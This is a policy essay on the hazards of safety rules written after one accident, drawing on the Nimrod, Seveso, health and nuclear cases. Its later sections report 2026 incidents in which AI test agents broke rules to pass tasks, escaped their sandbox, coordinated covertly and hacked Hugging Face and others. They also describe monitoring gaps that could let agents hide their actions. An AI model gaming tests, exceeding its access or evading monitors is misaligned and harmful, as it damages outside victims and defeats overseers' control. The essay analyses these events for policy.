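On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

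Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led that inquiry, described what had gone wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He said that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, with about 40% of the risks still unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case also failed to deal with the lack of fire suppression in the bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

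Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they looked for evidence to confirm it. He found the same habits in other military safety cases, which gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as if they were new. Consultants wrote many of them without examining the aircraft. Auditors checked that everyone had followed the process but not whether the argument was sound.

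Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints when he led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, about ten years after his report on Piper Alpha. Witnesses told him that railway safety cases had become bureaucratic, that companies relied too much on outside consultants to write them, and that auditors followed "paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice.

The danger in the Nimrod came from design changes made decades before its safety case. The safety case missed the best opportunity to find that danger, and it reassured people who might otherwise have kept looking. A rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel runs near hot pipes would have been much narrower than a duty to argue that the aircraft was safe, but a mechanic with a torch could have checked compliance.

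Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that they be shorter and written by the people who operate the equipment, and he wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the equipment was safe. UK MAA (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator set up after the inquiry, records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

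### Seveso, one accident at a time

The European law behind those first chemical plant reports takes its name from Seveso, where a factory released a cloud of poisonous dioxin in 1976. The Seveso directive of 1982 required companies that held large amounts of listed substances to identify their major hazards, take precautions and plan for emergencies. Lawmakers have widened it several times, usually after an accident showed what they had left out:

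| Accident | What happened | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | A pesticide plant leaked toxic gas and killed thousands | 1987: lower limits for several toxic gases |
| Sandoz warehouse near Basel, 1986 | Water used to fight a fire carried chemicals into the Rhine | 1988: wider coverage of storage |
| Baia Mare, Romania, 2000 | A dam at a gold works failed and released cyanide into rivers | 2003: some mineral processing and its waste ponds |
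| Enschede, Netherlands, 2000 | A fireworks depot exploded in a residential area | 2003: stricter limits for fireworks |
| Toulouse, France, 2001 | Ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser works | 2003: new limits, including for rejected material |

Some changes were less closely modelled on an accident. In 1996 a second directive introduced safety management systems and rules on building near dangerous sites. The building rules were prompted by Bhopal and a gas disaster in Mexico City, where many victims had lived close by, but they protect neighbours whatever substance is involved. The third directive, in 2012, mainly followed a change in how the European Union classifies chemicals.

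The law mostly works by quantity. Each listed substance has a threshold, and a site that holds several of them comes under the directive if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

where q is the amount on site and Q the threshold, with separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards. The lower thresholds are 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both, but 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the directive applies. This addition rule covers combinations that no accident has yet involved, but only if the substances are on the list or in one of its general categories.

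The Toulouse plant already came under the directive, but the directive's list did not properly cover rejected ammonium nitrate, which was stored in the warehouse that exploded. Lawmakers could have written a wider rule before the accident, because the danger was already known. Ammonium nitrate explosions had killed more than 500 people at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and more than 500 at Texas City in 1947.

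Revisions made the Seveso law much broader. But they usually added a danger only after it had killed someone or poisoned a river, so people living near the same danger elsewhere had to wait for the law to cover it.

### From three diseases to any health emergency

The International Health Regulations are the main international law on the spread of disease across borders. By the 1980s they required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 1995 the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to revise them, but the work moved slowly until SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. The regulations had not required China to report SARS, which killed 774 people.

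States adopted the new version in 2005. Instead of relying on a short list, health officials ask four questions about an event:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, including SARS, always require notification. WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, and its director general can declare an international emergency.

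This general test has worked for dangers that no list would have included. In February 2016 WHO declared an emergency over clusters of babies in Brazil born with unusually small heads, before scientists had established that the Zika virus was the cause.

The regulations clearly covered Covid-19, since a serious and unexpected pneumonia of unknown cause was spreading in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Yet WHO staff learned of it on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a local health authority's website. They asked the Chinese government for confirmation the next day and received a reply on 3 January, although the regulations require an initial reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome days before one of them published it on 11 January.

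WHO's procedure also took time. Its emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the director general declared an emergency only on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that he could have done so at least a week earlier. But the panel found that most governments did little in February, after the declaration, so an earlier one might have changed less than WHO's critics suppose.

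Many governments restricted travel against WHO's advice. Most had also missed the regulations' 2012 deadline for building up their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. The regulations carry no penalty for either, and honest reporting can hurt the country that does it. When scientists in southern Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days, which gives governments a reason not to report the next outbreak.

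The 2005 regulations were as broad as critics of backward-looking rules want, and governments broke them anyway. A broad duty to warn is still better than a narrow one, because it at least gave WHO grounds to demand an answer from China in January 2020, which WHO had lacked when SARS appeared.

In 2024 governments amended the regulations again. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee is meant to help states comply, but it cannot punish them. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and they took effect that September for the states that had not rejected them.

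WHO's members adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025, covering matters the regulations largely leave out, such as research and vaccine supply. They left the most disputed part, the terms on which countries share samples of dangerous viruses and receive vaccines in return, to an annex that negotiators were due to deliver by May 2026. States can sign the agreement only after WHO's assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

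### Pumps and generators for any cause

After the flood at Fukushima in 2011, many regulators asked nuclear plants to reassess the risks from floods and earthquakes. They also prepared for a plant losing power or cooling, whatever the cause.

In March 2012 the American nuclear regulator ordered every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool after losing all normal alternating-current power and its usual access to cooling water, even if every reactor on the site lost them at once. Plants first use installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Workers then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site. Finally, depots in Memphis and Phoenix send more equipment, which can reach any American plant within about a day.

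European regulators began with stress tests. Operators had to calculate how their plants would hold up in earthquakes and floods worse than they were designed for, and to look for the point at which slightly more water or shaking would suddenly make the situation much worse. They then had to assume that power and cooling had failed, however unlikely that was, and work out how long they had before the fuel was damaged. National regulators checked the results, and experts from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports. In 2012 the European Commission estimated that the resulting improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor.

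A rule that assumes a failure will happen doesn't need to predict its cause. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine has repeatedly lost its outside power since Russian forces occupied it in 2022. A rule about losing power covers shelled power lines, which a rule about tsunamis would not. The plant's ordinary diesel generators have kept the cooling going, so the portable equipment has not yet had a comparable test.

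Portable pumps need time and people, so they could not have stopped the power surge at Chernobyl, which took seconds. The equipment also has to survive whatever disabled the plant. In 2019 the American regulator's commissioners voted three to two against including in their permanent rule a general requirement to protect this equipment from floods and earthquakes as severe as the latest estimates. The majority preferred to deal with such hazards plant by plant. The two dissenters thought the majority had given up a central lesson of Fukushima.

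### When prevention fails

Anabtawi and Schwarcz (2013), in *Regulating Ex Post*, make the general case for this kind of protection in finance. By "ex post" they mean acting once a failure has begun, not writing rules after a disaster. They argue that prevention will always fall short, for three reasons. Some accidents are bound to happen in a system with many connections. The financial industry will resist any rules strict enough to stop them all. And very strict rules would discourage useful risks and encourage firms to find ways around the rules.

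Anabtawi and Schwarcz therefore propose two ways to limit the damage. One is a safety net that absorbs the losses of a failing firm or market, as when a central bank lends to a bank in trouble. The other is to break the links that let one failure cause another. Payment versus payment, which came too late for Herstatt's counterparties, does this for currency trades, and the basin at the dye works does it for solvent. They criticise the Dodd-Frank Act for relying too heavily on prevention.

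The most serious objection to rescuing firms is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. Rescues can also burden taxpayers, and officials may save firms that did not need saving. Anabtawi and Schwarcz think governments can manage these problems and the benefits of containing a crisis outweigh them. Mahoney would disagree, since he blames the 2008 crisis partly on lenders' expectation of rescue.

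The objection is much stronger for safety nets than for broken links. Lenders gain when a government rescues their bank, but nobody gains from a basin full of spilled solvent or a reactor that needs an emergency pump. Anabtawi and Schwarcz's argument may therefore apply better to physical accidents than to the banks they wrote about.

### What a broad rule asks of the regulator

An inspector can measure the thickness of a valve in a few minutes and get the same answer as a colleague, but judging a safety case requires noticing what the operator has left out. By March 1995 HSE's assessors had issued 588 formal notes about problems in engineering, risk analysis and management that were serious enough to prevent acceptance. A regulator as small as New Zealand's mines inspectorate would have had to take the companies' word.

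Even a strong regulator can turn a goal-setting rule back into a command. British operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable". Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that many operators now take this to mean the lowest level the regulator will permit, and that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation. Such operators lack both the freedom of a goal-setting rule and the certainty of a prescriptive one.

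Britain's offshore rules combine fixed requirements with the safety case. In 1995 the government added regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response, with a code of practice. Some managers complained of a return to prescription and feared that it would weaken the safety case. But the mixture is justified, because a short list of fixed requirements still protects workers when an operator argues its case badly, and the safety case requires the operator to look for hazards they miss. The fixed requirements should be easy for inspectors to check, and the regulator needs enough skilled people to read the cases properly.

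### Review and expiry

Lawmakers can also write a date for reconsideration into the rule itself. The British offshore regulations contain such a clause. According to *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* (Burger, 2019), the government must examine what the rules were meant to achieve, how far they have achieved it and whether those aims are still right. It must also consider whether less regulation would be enough. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020) recommended keeping the rules.

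A review of this kind can remove a rule that costs too much, but it doesn't specifically require anyone to look for hazards the rule misses. Officials could correct this by requiring reviewers to list the accidents and near misses since the last review that fell outside the rule, and to explain why each should stay outside. Toulouse's rejected fertiliser might have come up in such a review if the reviewers had also counted accidents from before the directive.

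Romano and Mahoney favour expiry dates for laws passed in a crisis. An expiry date is stronger than a review, but it can end a programme that no review has found unnecessary. This happened to the American programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorists, which Congress created in 2006 and renewed several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted to extend it again, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites.

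For safety rules, a compulsory review with a published answer is therefore usually safer than automatic expiry. With automatic expiry, a rule can end because legislators ran out of time to renew it, even though the danger that prompted it remains. Expiry makes more sense for an emergency measure that nobody had time to test, provided an older rule comes back into force when the measure ends.

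## What governments and companies did after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Other developers also disclosed incidents, and by late November companies, American states, the White House and the Chinese government had announced or proposed safety measures. But several earlier AI safety rules, as written, already covered the kind of failure that occurred in July.

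### What happened

To measure how well its models could attack computer systems, OpenAI gave them hacking tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet connection, and switched off some safeguards so the results would show their full abilities. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

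The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had reached the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, and that a team inside the company noticed. In early July, agents also caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company has since conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

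Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents too. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had broken into an Australian government data portal connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

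Like the spill at the dye works, the July incident had several parts. The technical cause was that the agents would break rules to pass a test and could get out of their sandbox. An adviser at the security firm Huntress, quoted by TechCentral.ie, puts much of the blame on about 200 test tasks that were impossible to solve. The channel of harm was the route from the sandbox to the internet and on to other companies' computers. The response failed because OpenAI did too little about the signs in May and took six days after the attack ended to detect it.

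### Pauses and repairs at OpenAI

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The July break-in happened while the company was testing models it had already built, so a pause in training could not repair the sandbox. The pause did give engineers time to work before a more capable model arrived.

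After the September incident, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

The security plan OpenAI published in August addresses all three parts of the incident. Stricter network limits and better isolated sandboxes close the channel of harm, whatever makes an agent try to leave. OpenAI also promised to monitor its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task, more closely. To address the response failure, staff are to escalate alerts faster and pause some activity if they cannot quickly explain an alert. Changes to training are meant to make models less inclined to cheat. The Basel Committee and the drafters of the 1986 conventions each addressed much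 less of what had gone wrong, but they had to get governments to agree, while OpenAI was changing its own systems.

OpenAI then tested the repairs by having teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. This was the least backward-looking part of OpenAI's response because it searched for routes that no agent had yet used in an incident, though it was still a search for ways out of a sandbox. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether there are more difficult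 ones.

OpenAI has also called for developers to write safety cases before large training runs. The check would then come before training and testing, when the agents in these incidents did their damage. But British oil companies had to persuade a regulator that could refuse their safety cases. A developer that only had to persuade itself could more easily produce the sort of paperwork that Haddon-Cave found for the Nimrod.

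### Outsiders inside the companies

The other main account of the July attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the investigation.

The investigators had better access than Steinberg, who never got the control room records from Chernobyl, but OpenAI set the terms. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company let them into its offices for only a few days and limited their investigation to the week of the attack. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months in less depth, so there is no detailed independent account of the period in which the company might have prevented the attack. The investigators used AI models to help read the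 agents' records. METR's chief scientist said this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

METR and Redwood carried out a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and published their findings on 22 October. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. In September Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies.

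Evaluators of this kind can improve the diagnosis and may notice precursors, and they are not limited to one kind of failure. Their weakness is that they depend on the companies. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to keep working with them.

### What earlier rules already covered

Governments had written several AI safety rules before any of this happened. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tells developers of the most advanced models how they can comply with the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks that they must assess:

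- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The July incident involved both loss of control and a cyberattack, so it was the kind of failure the code was written to address. After the incidents, the European Commission asked about companies' security practices, which it could do without a new rule. Such questions may expose weak containment, but they do not by themselves oblige anyone to fix it. The weak point in the existing rules is the AI Act's product-based definition of a serious incident, which fits the July incident poorly.

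California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 after vetoing a stronger bill the year before. Large developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The risks they must assess include a model evading oversight while the company uses it internally (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, 2026).

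Yet state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines a critical incident mostly by its consequences. Some categories require a death or an injury, and nobody died in the Hugging Face attack. Others refer to catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

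SB 53 therefore named the right kind of failure but, like the nuclear notification convention, set the reporting threshold so high that it excluded precursors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators could later write better rules. The omission matters more for SB 53 than for the nuclear convention because an escape that kills nobody is the sort of evidence those legislators need.

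The threshold may partly be the result of bargaining. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have signed the first.

New York and Illinois followed California's model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Tam's *United States* reports that SB 315 in Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Audits might have found a weak sandbox before the agents did, but neither law could have helped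 in July because these requirements had not yet taken effect.

### California's second attempt

OpenAI proposed changes to SB 53 on 22 August. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get around other organisations' security and compromise confidential information. It also wanted cybersecurity measures to cover the whole development process, with special attention to models that try to evade internal controls. The proposal closely matches the July attack and would fill a gap, but it covers only one kind of failure.

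In September, Newsom asked a panel of four experts for a broader review, and he published their recommendations on 18 November. The experts want the state to set baseline safety standards, license auditors and perhaps assign those auditors to companies. They would also extend incident reporting and shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under their proposals, the state could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refused to act (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

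OpenAI disclosed the July attack two days after detecting it, so a 48-hour deadline that ran from detection would have made little difference. The shutdown power would not have helped either, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone and was not refusing to contain them. A wider definition of a reportable incident could have mattered much more. If OpenAI had been required to report in May that its models had reached the internet, state officials would have had more than six weeks to ask what it was doing about it.

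The panel also addressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, although none of the 2026 incidents involved it. The panel recommended that the state be able to limit recursive self-improvement and that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

These are still only recommendations, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December. Newsom has signed two related bills, SB 813 on organisations that verify AI safety and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors, and ordered agencies to implement them faster. The incidents may have hastened these bills, but both were introduced in early 2025, so officials were again using solutions prepared before the incidents.

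In the same week as the panel's report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, developers will have a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, even by routes that no rule covers. But a court cannot award damages for a precursor that harmed nobody.

### The White House accord

In June, President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine advanced AI models before release. The order came too early to be a response to the Hugging Face attack. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says Trump was seemingly reacting to the cybersecurity risks of such models.

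On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and assign a board committee to oversee the results.

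The accord names threats from cyberattacks, biological agents and chemicals, as well as models that hack or gain unintended access to technical systems. The last item describes what happened in July, which is better evidence that the incidents influenced the accord than the date alone. The list is also broader than the incidents, none of which involved a biological or chemical weapon.

The accord's weakness is enforcement. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, does not appoint an agency to supervise companies and does not specify what auditors must test. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it also does not require companies to report incidents to a regulator, and that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.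 Like New Zealand's mining law, the accord sets goals, and the government has little capacity to check whether companies meet them.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report is due around 1 February 2027, 120 days after the announcement. Lee and Hedlin say it is also working on ways for the government to receive reports of AI incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot make reporting mandatory.

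Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The Indian Express that he believed the July attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting was still voluntary. He wants to require companies to report incidents and containment failures. He has also asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a way to shut down dangerous models. In late November Tam wrote that none of the federal proposals had become law. Any that do not pass will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). That may improve the chances of new versions, though Trump could veto them.

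Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, in *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), the bill would let a court stop a model that threatened to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. A high threshold makes more sense for a court order than for a duty to report, but nothing publicly known about the July attack suggests that the attack would have met this threshold.

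### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 and 26 September the American and Chinese governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let each side promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The closest precedent is the 1986 duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident.

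The US-China channel addresses the response failure but would not help keep agents inside a sandbox. It would mainly help prevent a misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that agents breaking into its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

The nuclear convention listed the facilities it covered and the information a state had to supply, but the two governments have published nothing comparable for AI. An investor quoted in the same article asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A broad definition would cover failures that nobody has seen yet. But if the definition stays open, each government can decide that an embarrassing event does not count, as Italy feared in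 1986.

Another difference is that the Soviet state ran its own reactors, so its officials could find out what had happened at Chernobyl. American AI models belong to private companies, and Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires those companies to report safety incidents to the government. The US government might therefore have nothing to pass on. China's government has more authority over companies but divides AI supervision among several agencies.

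Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, but it gave no details of the channel. CNA wrote the next day that the White House had not yet published an account of the meeting.

### Which measures did the incidents prompt?

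The table compares the main measures. The third column separates causes that somebody has stated from those that rest only on timing.

| Rule or measure | Date | What prompted it | Kinds of failure covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | The AI Act; no single incident | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Concern about catastrophic harm; no single incident | Catastrophic risks, including evasion of oversight; high threshold for reports |
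| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | California's example | Similar to SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | California's example | Similar to SB 53, with yearly audits |
| OpenAI's pauses and repairs | August to October 2026 | Its own incidents, as it states | Agents escaping or acting without permission |
| OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 | August 2026 | The July attack; timing and close fit | Models evading security during development |
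| US-China incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Timing only | "Incidents", not yet defined |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Timing, supported by its wording | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, unintended access |
| California panel's recommendations | November 2026 | The incidents, as the governor's office states | Escapes, other emergencies and self-improving AI |

The California governor's announcement, quoted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), says that the recommendations came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. This explicit link is stronger evidence that the incidents prompted the recommendations than timing alone, though politicians have reasons to link proposals to famous events, especially a governor who may run for president.

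There is no such statement for the channel with China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official wording from both governments, and neither passage gives an incident as the reason. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced the plan before the two leaders met. The July attack may well have encouraged the two governments, but as rivals they had reasons to want such a channel anyway.

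Claims about the rest of the world need even more caution. Інше ТВ writes that governments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Britain rushed to pass strict laws after an Anthropic test model sent 20 visa applications and a false murder report to the authorities. Its evidence is that the laws came later. Several of its examples concern fake videos of real people or chatbots that talk to children, which have little to do with agents escaping from tests. Інше ТВ itself reports that China was already preparing a general AI law in the summer, while the European Union was postponing parts of its AI Act.

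## Would AI standards written after one incident miss the next kind of failure?

The worry about AI standards rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The first grave incident will shape the standard.
2. Drafters will fit the standard to that incident.
3. The next grave failure will be of another kind.

If all three premises are true, the standard will miss the next serious failure. But a reader can find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. Someone who gives the first premise a 70% chance of being true, and each later premise a 70% chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all three together only about a 34% chance.

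The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it may not count as the first grave incident. It is still the best available guide to how governments would respond to one.

### Does an incident write the standard?

Some of the best evidence that a single incident influences AI rules comes from California, where the governor named one in his drafting instructions. When Governor Newsom ordered his expert review in September, he wanted the definition of a reportable incident to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

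Much of the rest of the order had been proposed before the attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required the largest developers to accept outside auditors and build a "kill switch". Both ideas returned in the order. Other governments had also started before the attack. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) describe rules in China, the European Union and American states as converging on documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, though they still urge China to make these documents compulsory. The 2026 incidents seem to have made politicians more willing to act on existing proposals, much as Birkland found with earthquakes and oil spills.

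An incident might also produce no standard at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. It argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals a larger danger, would not by itself make the racers cooperate, although people who study AI risk often expect it to. The paper's reason is that a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally.

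As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 50, a disaster is worth −100 to each side, and the chance of disaster is 10% whoever wins. Leading is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 and following is worth −10, so leading is better by 50. If a warning shot convinces both sides that a disaster would be worth −1,000, leading is worth −50 and following −100, so leading is still better by 50. If one side believes that its own AI has a 5% risk of disaster and its rival's has a 10% risk, the warning raises that side's advantage from leading from 55 to 100.

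But a warning can make an agreement to stop more valuable. At a cost of 1,000, even the winner expects a net loss, so both sides would do better if they agreed to stop. The warning doesn't make either side more likely to keep that agreement, though. According to the paper, a disaster could still slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers pay for harm to others.

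A warning has sped things up before. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the United States reacted to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year Congress had passed a law to put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But Sputnik was a rival's success, whereas an AI accident would be at least partly a failure, so politicians might react either to what the AI had been able to do or to the fact that nobody had stopped it.

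### How closely would drafters copy the incident?

Newsom's instruction could lead to a rule as narrow as OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 if legislators only add escapes to the list of reportable incidents. State officials would then learn of an agent that left its sandbox but not of a released model that helped someone make a toxin and injure three people, because SB 53 counts such harm only when it reaches the catastrophic threshold.

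The Institute for Law & AI has recommended wording that would cover both. Under its proposal, developers would report any death or serious injury to which a model materially contributed through a weapon, a cyberattack or other crime, or a loss of control. They would also report any case in which a model evaded its developer's controls, whether or not anyone was hurt. The institute says it wants to capture warning shots outside cybersecurity.

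California's officials also had more than one danger in mind. In the preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom mentions both people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons and agents that defeated security measures. The European Union's list of risks was broad before any of this happened. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before they told the public.

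A broad list of risks is not enough if the duty to report is narrow. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public collection of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the European AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident seems to cover harm to property only if the damage is physical. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding.

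The European drafters had therefore named cyberattacks as a risk, but regulators still received no report of one. The claim that a standard will copy the last incident is weak when applied to the list of dangers developers must consider, but stronger when applied to the definition of a reportable incident. That definition determines what regulators can learn before the next disaster.

### How different could the next failure be?

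The broadest survey of possible failures comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They group the risks of general-purpose AI as follows:

| Source of risk | Examples | Evidence when they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams and fake intimate images | Well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are |
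| Malicious use | Manipulation of people's beliefs | Effective in experiments; documented in the real world but not widespread |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions; practical obstacles are hard to assess |
| Malfunction | Unreliable output | Common, including invented facts and faulty code |
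| Malfunction | Loss of control | Systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving |
| Effects on society | Fewer jobs, weaker independent judgment | Early and mixed |

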